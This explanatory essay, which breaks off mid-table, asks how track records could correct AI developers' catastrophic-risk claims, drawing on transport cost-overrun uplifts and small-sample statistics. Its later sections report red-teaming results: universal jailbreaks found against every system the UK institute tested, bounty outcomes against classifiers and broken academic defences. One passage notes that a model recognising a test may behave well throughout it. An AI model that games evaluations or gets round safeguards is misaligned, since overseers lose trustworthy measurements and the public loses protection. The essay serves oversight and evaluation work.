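# What track record could be used to correct AI developers' risk claims

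## How past projects correct cost estimates, and what AI risk claims lack

Reference class forecasting predicts how a project will turn out from how similar projects turned out. It is used mainly in public works, where planners usually underestimate the cost of roads and railways. A government that knows how far past estimates fell short can add that percentage to a new budget. The past projects are the reference class, and the added percentage is the uplift.

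Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now publish risk claims, which are judgements about how dangerous a model is or how well their protections contain the danger. The most serious concern catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale, either because people misuse a model or because of the model's own actions. A reader might want to correct these claims the way a transport ministry corrects a budget, especially since the company making the claim also sells the model. But no AI catastrophe has occurred, so nobody can compare the claims with outcomes. A correction would have to use some other record of past claims and outcomes, and judging a substitute requires knowing what the transport method uses.

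### Inside and outside views

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished two kinds of information that forecasters may have. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels of that type sell. People rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. Kahneman and Tversky attributed the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take or what it will cost, to neglecting distributional information. For example, a building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and a planner who considers each step separately tends to miss that.

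They called this piecemeal method the "internal approach" and recommended an "external" one, which starts with how long such projects usually last. The two are now called the inside view and the outside view. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo used the term "inside view" in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* in 1993.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells an example from Kahneman, who had joined a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how many months the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He saw nothing that made the present team better than those. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the accuracy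 of the forecast based on comparable teams a fluke and declined to count it as evidence for the method. He made the more modest claim that a well-chosen set of comparable projects shows roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes shows that a team's own forecast is far from it.

An outside view need not discard the expert's judgement. Kahneman and Tversky proposed pulling the expert's guess toward the average of the class, by an amount that depends on how well such guesses have done:

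corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (guess − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type average 4,000, and the publisher can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky converted that 80% into a rough ρ of 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus 1). The corrected estimate is the average plus 0.6 of the 8,000-copy difference, or 8,800 copies. A publisher whose guesses were no better than chance would have a ρ of zero and should predict 4,000 for every book of that type.

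Everything in that calculation except the guess itself comes from a record or someone's memory of one. Forecasters without a record do badly. In studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value, but the value typically fell outside more than a quarter of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception, which Kahneman and Tversky attributed to repetition and to feedback after each forecast. A developer judging the chance of an AI catastrophe has no such repetition or feedback.

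### A road budget with an 80% chance of holding

Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher then at Aalborg University in Denmark, turned the outside view into an official procedure for the British government. His *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004) sets out three steps. The planner finds a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, works out how the outcomes in that class were distributed, and places the new project in the distribution.

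For roads the class held 172 completed projects, 128 of them British trunk roads and motorways and the rest in Denmark, Sweden and the United States. Flyvbjerg measured each one the same way:

overrun = (final cost − estimated cost) ÷ estimated cost

The estimated cost is the budget at the time of the decision to build, and the final cost is the total in the accounts at completion. Both are in constant prices so that inflation does not count as error. When the 172 overruns are ranked from smallest to largest, the 80% point falls at about the 138th project, where the overrun is 32%. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget therefore adds 32%, so a motorway first estimated at £100 million gets a budget of £132 million. Planners who want more or less certainty use a different point in the ranking, as Flyvbjerg's road figures show.

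| Chance of staying within budget | Uplift | Budget for a £100 million road |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | £115 million |
| 80% | 32% | £132 million |
| 90% | 45% | £145 million |

Using the uplift means assuming that the new road's planners are about as good at estimating as their predecessors. Flyvbjerg allows a lower uplift only for managers with evidence that they are significantly better.

His matching example for a metro line contains an error. Adding a 57% uplift to £300 million gives £471 million, but the 2004 guidance and the 2006 article both list £504 million. That is the total with a 68% uplift, which Flyvbjerg lists for a 90% chance of staying within a rail budget.

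Uplifts also depend on which class of projects is used. The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) raises the 80% uplift for roads to 47%, based on 977 projects from around the world. For the 202 British projects in that set, it is 37%. The consultants who did the work advised the department to use the British class for road costs, because most of their statistical tests found that British roads differed from the others. Some evidence suggests that the correction works. In a covering note to separate research on rail projects, the department reported that estimates which already included uplifts and contingencies rose by only 7% on average from one project stage to the next.

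Flyvbjerg attributed low estimates to honest optimism and to strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately understate costs to win approval over rival projects. The uplift corrects for both because it depends only on what past projects cost, not on why their planners were wrong. Honest optimists should welcome the correction, but a city competing for rail funds has no reason to correct its own figures unless every other city does too. For strategic misrepresentation, Flyvbjerg recommended independent review and penalties for misleading forecasts. AI developers also compete with one another, and a frank statement of risk could lose a company customers or invite regulation, so it would be rash to assume that all their errors are honest.

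He also conceded that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any on record, and that a suitable reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Both limits matter a good deal for AI.

### The missing final figure

The road example works because somebody wrote down an estimate before the outcome, the accounts later showed the final cost in the same unit, and this happened many times on similar projects. AI developers also write down claims, and they release models often enough that a collection of claims is building up. But for catastrophic risk, they have no final figure to compare those claims with.

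The absence of any catastrophe is weak evidence about the size of the risk, so it is a poor substitute for a project's final cost. Suppose a developer releases ten models and each has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 per model, that chance would be 99.9%. An uneventful record is likely in both cases, although one risk is a hundred times the other.

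The form of the claims also makes them harder to correct. Some are verbal grades. Anthropic has called the risk of catastrophe from its models' own misaligned actions "very low" in its risk reports, the long documents in which a developer argues for an overall judgement. Nobody can apply a 32% uplift to "very low", and readers can't tell whether it means one in a thousand or one in a million. A more common kind of claim concerns a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised to add protections. In the system card that accompanies a new model, the developer states that the model has not reached the threshold, or that it cannot rule this out. These claims contain no percentages either, but unlike verbal grades, they can be contradicted by later testing. Developers rarely give a probability for a particular model over a particular period.

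In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a vastly capable system before releasing one. Legislators have asked for less. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework (a policy on which risks they test for and what they will do about them) and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. As of late 2026, a developer could comply without stating a probability. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks signatories to estimate how probable and how severe a harm is, but accepts a grade in words. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that Congress require safety tests, published summaries and at least one independent evaluator, and give the government power to block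 dangerous releases. Quartz's report on the proposal mentions no numerical estimate of risk. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in 2026, comes a little closer to requiring one. Licensed assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering "the probability and magnitude" of each, which they could hardly do without some probability in mind. The bill would also require large developers to publish a framework covering their risk thresholds and how they assess models against them, but the list of required contents does not include a probability.

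### Forecasting a disaster and correcting a claimant

People already use reference classes for AI risk, but mostly to estimate the chance of catastrophe rather than to correct developers' claims. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff gathered classes of past events to which the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system more capable than people in every area, might belong. They included the extinction of large animals after humans arrived, the threat from asteroids, past inventions that people feared, and defects in cars, drugs and meat. The estimated chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes are used and how they are combined. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and asks readers to treat it as a starting point.

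That range is wide partly because of a gap that also affects the developers' claims. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the estimate has to rely on a statistical assumption made in advance. Under the assumption Freitas-Groff chose, if none of *n* feared inventions has caused extinction, the chance that the next one will is 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1). The result therefore depends heavily on how many inventions one counts as threatening, and Freitas-Groff's own versions run from 0.61% to 6.33%. He acknowledges that the assumption also strongly affects the result. Critics of such exercises complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits its argument. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others and that the spread of answers is informative.

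That calculation doesn't use anything that Anthropic, OpenAI or any other developer has said. Correcting a claimant means collecting the claimant's earlier statements, finding out how accurate each one was, and adjusting the newest statement accordingly. This is the use of a reference class at issue here. Transport ministries use one in the same way, since the 32% uplift describes how planners err when they estimate roads.

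Kahneman and Tversky wrote that development projects in different technologies may be impossible to compare by cost but easier to compare by percentage of cost overrun, because overruns reflect how realistic the planners were, and different projects share the causes of that. By the same reasoning, a developer's claims about a filter and about a catastrophe may share an author, a set of testing habits and a commercial interest. If its filter claims keep proving too optimistic, a reader has some ground for doubting the catastrophe claim. But the analogy is weaker than it looks, because overruns in every technology can be measured as a percentage of cost, while a broken filter and an underrated capability have no common unit.

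### Five tests for a record of past claims

The first test of a track record is relevance, or how well errors in the claims it covers predict errors in claims of catastrophic risk. Even a large record can fail this test completely. The 2020 transport update had data on 5,294 completed projects from Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, but excluded all of them from the class for new railways. Most were maintenance and enhancement jobs with a median size of £650,000, whose costs were a poor guide to the cost of a new line.

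A correction also depends on the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases. The same consultants considered fewer than 20 projects too small a class for proper forecasting. A record of a hundred successful attacks on one AI model's filter, all by one team using variations of one trick, has an effective sample size far below a hundred, because whatever made the first attack succeed probably made the others succeed too.

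It also matters whether the claim came before the outcome. Flyvbjerg took each road's estimate from the moment of approval where he could. Where none survived, he used the closest available estimate, typically a later one. He noted that this made the overruns look smaller than they were, because planners know more by then. An AI developer may likewise publish its claim after outside testers have shown it a weakness, or reword an old claim after events have gone against it, and either would reduce the measured error.

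Someone has to judge the outcome, and who judges can affect the answer. A road's outcome can mostly be judged from its completed accounts. But Flyvbjerg warned that even a road may have several forecasts and several versions of the final cost, so a manager filling in a questionnaire can choose the pair that makes the project look best. The judge of an AI claim is sometimes the developer itself. It may also be a researcher who gains a reputation by proving the developer wrong, which pushes the error the other way.

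The last test concerns cases missing from the record. Flyvbjerg had cost data on 353 projects, rejected 85 because the data were poor, and kept 252 after limiting the class to Europe and North America. Other projects had no data to offer, and he suspected that managers with bad overruns had been the least willing to supply any. He concluded that his uplifts were probably too low but could not say by how much. He left them unchanged because adjusting them would have brought back the guesswork that the method is meant to remove. Anyone collecting AI claims faces the same problem, because developers may keep quiet about failures that only they know of, and outside researchers seldom write up failed attempts to break a safeguard.

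## How a record of errors becomes a correction

The most direct way to check a claim about a rare disaster is to count the times the disaster could have happened and did not. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent cases, its probability is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations without a single death or complication. A surgeon with 100 such operations can claim that the complication rate is below about 3%, but not that it is zero.

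The 3 comes from the confidence level. If each case has probability *p* of going wrong, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%, and for small *p* this happens when *n* × *p* is close to 3. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts as 29 clean trials to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10, 299 for 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. Checking a claim of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000. If each case is the release of a new model, that means one release a day for more than 800 years. Two hundred releases without a catastrophe would show only that the risk per release is below 1.5%.

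A developer could count test prompts instead, since a computer can send 300,000 fairly quickly. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated what such a count can establish when testers try to draw harmful answers out of a model. It can establish a lot about common harms. By the usual 95% standard, 299 harmless answers are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100, and AdvBench, a public test set, has 520 prompts. For a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, harmless answers to all 520 would lower the odds that the model has that rate rather than half of it by only about a quarter of 1%, while a single harmful answer would nearly double them. For rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 harmless answers could not halve the odds.

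Those figures assume independent prompts, but one weakness in a model can cause failures on many prompts, and a model that recognises a test may behave well on every prompt in it. Published results don't always allow even a rough bound, since a reported 0% can't support one without the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds that developers reporting zero or near-zero failures counted different things. OpenAI counted repeated attempts at one task, and Anthropic counted separate challenges, with 30 attempts at each.

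Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, when some aircraft equipment had to fail less than once in a billion hours. In 1990, Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody could demonstrate such a rate for complex software before it entered service. They revisited the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and thought it still held. Faster computers had made long simulated tests practical, but engineers then had to ask whether they could trust the simulation.

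### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a different way to examine very small probabilities. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives that chance only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The argument might rest on a wrong theory, a model that leaves something out, or a slip in the arithmetic. The full risk has two parts:

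total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance it is flawed)

Suppose a developer claims a risk of 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that 5% of such arguments are flawed and that the risk is 1 in 1,000 when they are. Then

total risk = 0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.0000595

That is about 6 in 100,000, or six times the claim, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. In Ord and colleagues' example, a claim of one in a billion becomes just over one in a million once the reader allows for a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and a 1 in 1,000 risk if the flaw exists. A flaw could also hide a lower risk, an objection they considered, but almost any other value is higher than a claim that low.

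A track record can help estimate the chance that a developer's safety argument is flawed, because someone can collect past arguments and count how many were overturned by later evidence. There has been no catastrophe among models whose safety arguments failed, so the record can't supply the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues thought this was the hardest term to estimate, and the total risk depends heavily on it, as these results for a claim of 1 in 100,000 show.

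| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total with a 5% chance of a flaw | Total with a 20% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 100,000 | 2.8 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 in 100,000 | 21 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 51 in 100,000 | 201 in 100,000 |

Even so, the record constrains what a developer can consistently claim. If 5% of comparable arguments have failed, the second part of the sum stays below the claimed 1 in 100,000 only when the risk after a failure is under 1 in 5,000. A regulator can ask the developer to justify that figure. Ord and colleagues applied the same reasoning to fears that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and only 1 safety argument in 10,000 is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to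 be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument for a figure that low.

Careful arguments fail fairly often. Physicists have repeatedly published error margins for physical constants that turned out too narrow. One count found that 6.3 in 100,000 papers in medical journals were retracted, and the same researchers estimated that the figure would be 100 to 1,000 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a minimum for the rate of serious errors, since many such errors never lead to a retraction.

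A flaw in a risk analysis doesn't always mean danger, though. An influential safety analysis for an earlier American collider put one risk below 2 in a billion per year, using about 30 steps of reasoning. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far above the risk itself. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a gap, after the collider had run for five years. The analysis relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies, but nobody would be alive to observe a universe in which the Earth had not survived. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to under one in a trillion per year. Developers can fairly argue that some of their errors also don't mean the risk is higher, which is a good reason to keep the probability of harm given a flawed analysis well below 100%.

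A developer can also support its first argument, for example that a model lacks a dangerous ability, with a second, such as that safeguards would block the ability anyway. If the first argument has a 5% chance of a flaw and the second 10%, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is 0.5%. When nobody knows whether the flaws are independent, the bound in *R-BED* allows a chance of up to 5%, the smaller of the two. The same staff often write both arguments from the same tests, so a careful reader would stay near 5% until the developer shows that the flaws are independent.

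Assessors can also judge the chance of a flaw by reading the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Assessors check the logic, put a probability on each piece of evidence and combine the probabilities into confidence in the top claim. This is an inside view, and few people keep the count of how often similar arguments failed that would give an outside view. Littlewood and Strigini complained that even in safety-critical software, nobody records how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

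### Estimating a failure rate from few claims

Suppose developers have made 40 checkable claims and later tests contradicted 6 of them. The observed failure rate is 15%, but 40 cases are too few to take that at face value. Beta-binomial updating is a standard way to allow for this. The analyst first expresses an opinion about the rate, called a prior, as a number of imaginary earlier cases, *a* failures and *b* successes, and then adds the real cases to them:

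estimated failure rate = (*a* + failures) ÷ (*a* + *b* + cases)

Setting *a* and *b* to 1 treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start and gives an estimate of 7 ÷ 42, or 17%. If the 40 claims are also independent, there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between 8% and 27%.

The choice of prior matters most when there have been no failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) compares several priors that statisticians regard as neutral. After ten cases without a failure, their upper 95% limits ranged from almost zero to 24%. Winkler and his colleagues preferred priors based on existing knowledge. In their example, an old injection used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 patients per 10,000, and none of the first 167 patients given a new one has reacted. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of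 1.8%, more than ten times the known risk of the old injection. A prior centred on the old injection's record gives 0.11%. An analyst could likewise use the failure rate of established AI companies as the starting estimate for a new one.

They also warned against using a cautious upper limit in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% with the 3/*n* limit as the false-alarm rate, but 5.3% with the average estimate, so the cautious number made the illness look less likely. In the formula of Ord and colleagues, the total risk rises linearly with the chance of a flaw, so the average is the number to use there too.

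### Forty claims from four developers

The range of 8% to 27% is too narrow if the 40 claims came from four companies, because one company's claims tend to fail together. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with a formula for the effective sample size:

effective sample size = claims ÷ (1 + (claims per developer − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 when a developer's claims fail independently of one another and 1 when they all hold or all fail together. At 0.5, with ten claims per developer, the 40 claims give as much evidence as 40 ÷ 5.5, or about 7, independent claims.

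| Correlation within each developer | Worth of 40 claims from 4 developers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 |

If 1 of 7 independent claims had failed, the estimated failure rate would be 22%, with a 90% range of 5% to 47%. More claims from the same four companies would hardly narrow that range. If claims from the same company have a correlation of 0.5, 400 claims from four companies provide as much information as just under 8 independent claims, while 40 claims spread over 20 companies provide as much as about 27. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and they hire from one another and use many of the same tests. This adds correlation between companies, which the formula does not include.

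Nobody has measured the correlation between AI risk claims from the same company, and four companies are too few to measure it well. A value of 0.5 is high, because it implies that some companies' claims nearly always hold up and others' often fail. An analyst without an estimate can at least show the result for several values.

### Giving a less relevant record partial weight

Most claims that can be checked, such as those about filters, are less relevant than claims about catastrophe and should count for less. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they want to use an old drug trial to help interpret a new one. One of their tools, the power prior, multiplies the influence of the old data by a weight from 0, which discards them, to 1, which treats them as if they came from the new trial. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) shows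 that the old data count as roughly their number of cases times the weight, so seven claims at a weight of 0.5 count as about three and a half. *From priors to performance* (2026) explains that each old data set can have its own weight, so an analyst could give safeguard tests more weight than incident reports, or less.

Lowering the weight moves the estimate toward the prior, which may not be what the developer wants. The next table applies two priors to the seven effective claims with one failure. The open-minded prior consists of one imaginary failure and one imaginary success. The trusting prior is a belief that 1% of arguments are flawed, held as firmly as if it came from ten earlier cases.

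| Weight on the record | Chance of a flaw, open-minded prior | Chance of a flaw, trusting prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 4% |
| 1 | 22% | 6% |

A developer who dismisses its filter record as irrelevant therefore still needs some other reason for anyone to adopt the trusting prior.

In drug trials, the data can help set the weight given to old results, because statisticians can see how far the old and new results agree. But *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, 2023) proves that as data accumulate, the weight shrinks to zero if the old and new data differ at all, yet doesn't settle at one when they match perfectly. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) reaches a similar result. For catastrophic risk there are no new results to compare with the old, so a person must set the weight. A developer benefits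 from a low weight if its record is bad and a high one if it is good, and the reverse is true for its critics. The safest arrangement is probably for a regulator or independent panel to fix the weight before anyone compiles the record, and to publish the corrected estimates for higher and lower weights as well.

### Choosing the class

All of these calculations require someone to decide first which past claims belong in the record. A developer's claim that its new model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, could be grouped with the developer's own past claims, all developers' claims about biology, companies' claims about the safety of their products in general, or expert assurances that a disaster won't happen. These classes probably have quite different failure rates, and nothing in the claim shows which one is correct. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.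 British transport officials faced a mild version of it when their road uplift came out at 47% or 37% depending on which countries they counted.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions faces some version of the reference class problem, though many people treat it as a defect of theories that define probability as a frequency. He suggested that probability is always relative to a description, so there is no single true probability. That resolves the puzzle about what the probability is, but he conceded that people still have to decide which description to act on.

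Data can help in choosing a reference class when outcomes are available. In 2009 the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed that courts choose between classes with a standard statistical test that favours a good fit to past cases and penalises needless detail. A University of Kent blog post on medical decisions says the advantage is consistency, since two practitioners with the same data would pick the same class. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem, though no statistical method solves it for a single case. A regulator who corrects hundreds of claims can check that the corrections are right on average across developers and types of claim, but a minister deciding about one model can't.

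A harder objection is that AI catastrophe has no valid reference class at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) accept that membership in a reference class is always a matter of degree, but they consider human extinction through AI too unlike any past event for its probability to be calculated. They argue that animal extinctions, industrial revolutions and deadly accidents are no guide to whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of one. They also argue that there is no tested theory for deriving the risk, as there is for asteroid impacts. That leaves only guesses, which vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the upper-quartile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the lower-quartile estimate among experienced forecasters.

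They also argue that a good track record can't justify trusting the guesses. Imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates every risk below 1%, sometimes enormously. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Underestimates are different, because a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty under the same rule.

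One reply is that decisions can't wait for a proper reference class. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, but NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting. Risk managers routinely use rough expert probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice. This reply works better against the demand for certainty than against the objection to basing policy on forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor would let companies use forecasts in their own decisions, but they think a government needs a justification the public can examine before it restricts people's freedom. A reader commented under their essay that if the estimates are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would make matters worse either.

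The other reply is that correcting a developer requires a class of past claims, not of AI catastrophes, and many past claims have known outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves approve of forecasts about AI milestones, because such events recur and forecasters can show skill at them, provided someone defines the outcome clearly. A claim that a model hasn't reached a capability threshold is close to a milestone forecast, so their objection doesn't rule out estimating the chance that a developer's argument is flawed. It does fully apply to estimating the risk if the argument is flawed, and I can't see a reply to it there. Anyone who puts that risk at 1 in 1,000 is guessing. But a developer's own "very low" is also a guess about an unprecedented event, and a reader who rejects the 1 in 1,000 for lack of a class has no better reason to accept the developer's estimate.

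### What developers would do about a scored record

No regulator yet corrects AI risk claims from a record, so the effect of such corrections on developers has to be inferred from their incentives. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety tests and warned that fixed measures invite gaming. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

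The easiest way for a developer to improve its record would be to claim less. Instead of stating that a model has not reached a threshold, it could write that it "cannot rule out" the threshold, which later tests can hardly contradict. This has some benefit, since under many safety frameworks that wording obliges the developer to add protections. But if a company used it for every model, its claims would no longer distinguish the dangerous ones. A developer could also pad its record with claims that nobody would dispute, such as that a small model can't design a weapon. Six failures in 40 claims is a rate of 15%, but adding 60 such claims would lower it to 6%.

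A company could also make its errors harder to find by giving outside testers less time or access. Judging by the retraction figures, this effect might be large, since the estimated rate under close scrutiny was between 16 and 160 times the raw rate. A company that welcomed testers would look worse than one that kept them out, and its risk claims would be corrected more heavily as a result.

Developers might also understate their risk claims to offset the correction. If a regulator multiplied every claim by six, a company could divide its claim by six first. Banks face the same temptation, because supervisors multiply their capital requirements when their loss forecasts fail too often. Ord and colleagues' formula is less vulnerable to this because it adds the flaw term separately. In the earlier example, cutting the claim from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 600,000 lowers the total only from 6 to 5.2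 in 100,000. A developer would gain more by disputing which of its past arguments had failed.

A regulator could block most of these moves by fixing the list of claims, their wording and the amount of outside testing before each release. Secrecy is harder to deal with, and Littlewood and Strigini asked in 2011 for ways to counter the commercial incentives behind it. A regulator could assign a developer that refuses outside testers the worst failure rate among developers that admitted them, so that refusing never improves its score. With four companies in the record, that rate would be based on about ten claims.

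## Tests of safeguards against what developers said of them

Outsiders can check claims about safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, more easily than any other risk claim. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and many add classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. Anyone with an account can look for a jailbreak, a method of getting past these protections, and an attempt takes hours or weeks. Developers worry most about a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. It can help an attacker with every step of a plan, while a narrower jailbreak may help with only one.

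### Every system the British institute tested

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has examined leading models since November 2023. Its researchers act as attackers, often with the developer's cooperation. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

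UK AISI tested the safeguards of two leading models, released six months apart, against requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model's safeguards and more than 7 hours to break the later model's, which *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as a 40-fold increase in effort. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. It also cautions that whether a model answers may not be a good guide to risk, because the answer could be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

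The seven-hour figure applies to the best-defended part of a well-defended model. Some other recent models were jailbroken with basic, widely available methods. Protection also varies within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a model that testers needed about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A developer could therefore correctly report strong results in a system card even as people online post toxic answers from the same model on the day of its release.

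AISI also found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, with ability accounting for only about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that safeguards are strong mostly where developers have spent effort and money on them. That is a reason to keep a separate record for each developer, because a company's past spending may predict its next safeguards better than the rest of the industry's results do.

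AISI's record supplies a base rate but can't be used to correct individual claims, because the institute doesn't name the models in its comparisons and nobody can match a result with what the developer had said. AISI has studied more than 30 systems but doesn't say how many of them it tried to jailbreak. If it tried only ten, then ten successes in ten attempts give a 92% chance that it would break the next system too, under a prior that treats every success rate as equally likely. If those ten were similar enough to count as only four independent cases, the estimate would still be 83%.

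Later work doesn't suggest that the base rate has fallen. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation could reverse some of the rise in the expert hours needed to find such jailbreaks.

### Hours of testing without a jailbreak

Developers often support claims about a safeguard by reporting how much testing failed to break it. When Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025, it reported that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, for prizes of up to $15,000, without finding a universal jailbreak. It warned that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak. In February it put a newer version online for a week and invited the public to extract answers to eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly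 3,700 hours on it, and four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Whether the January claim failed depends on how it is read. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak show that testers of that kind would find fewer than one per 1,000 hours. One in 3,700 hours is within that bound. But a reader who took the result to mean that no universal jailbreak existed was proved wrong within weeks. Claims about academic defences have held up less well. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

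The 3/*n* rule also assumes that every hour of testing is equally useful, which is far from true. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with what it called "our strongest set of safeguards to date". AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI had supplied those requests, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. The jailbreak didn't contradict OpenAI's claim, which only compared GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's earlier models.

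OpenAI reported testing the safeguards of its next model, GPT-5.6, more intensively than those of any earlier release, including over 700,000 hours of computing time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* (Callahan, 2026), a trade-press article, reports that AISI still found universal jailbreaks before the launch. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again, so those methods may not have worked on the released model. But the number of hours is a poor guide to what a skilled team will find. Developers who want their testing hours to count as evidence should also publish who the testers were, what access they had and whether earlier testers of similar skill had succeeded.

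### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published on 29 July 2026. It used an automated toolkit that sent several hundred thousand prompts, with requests covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these domains, and it estimated how many dollars an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find one.

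| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
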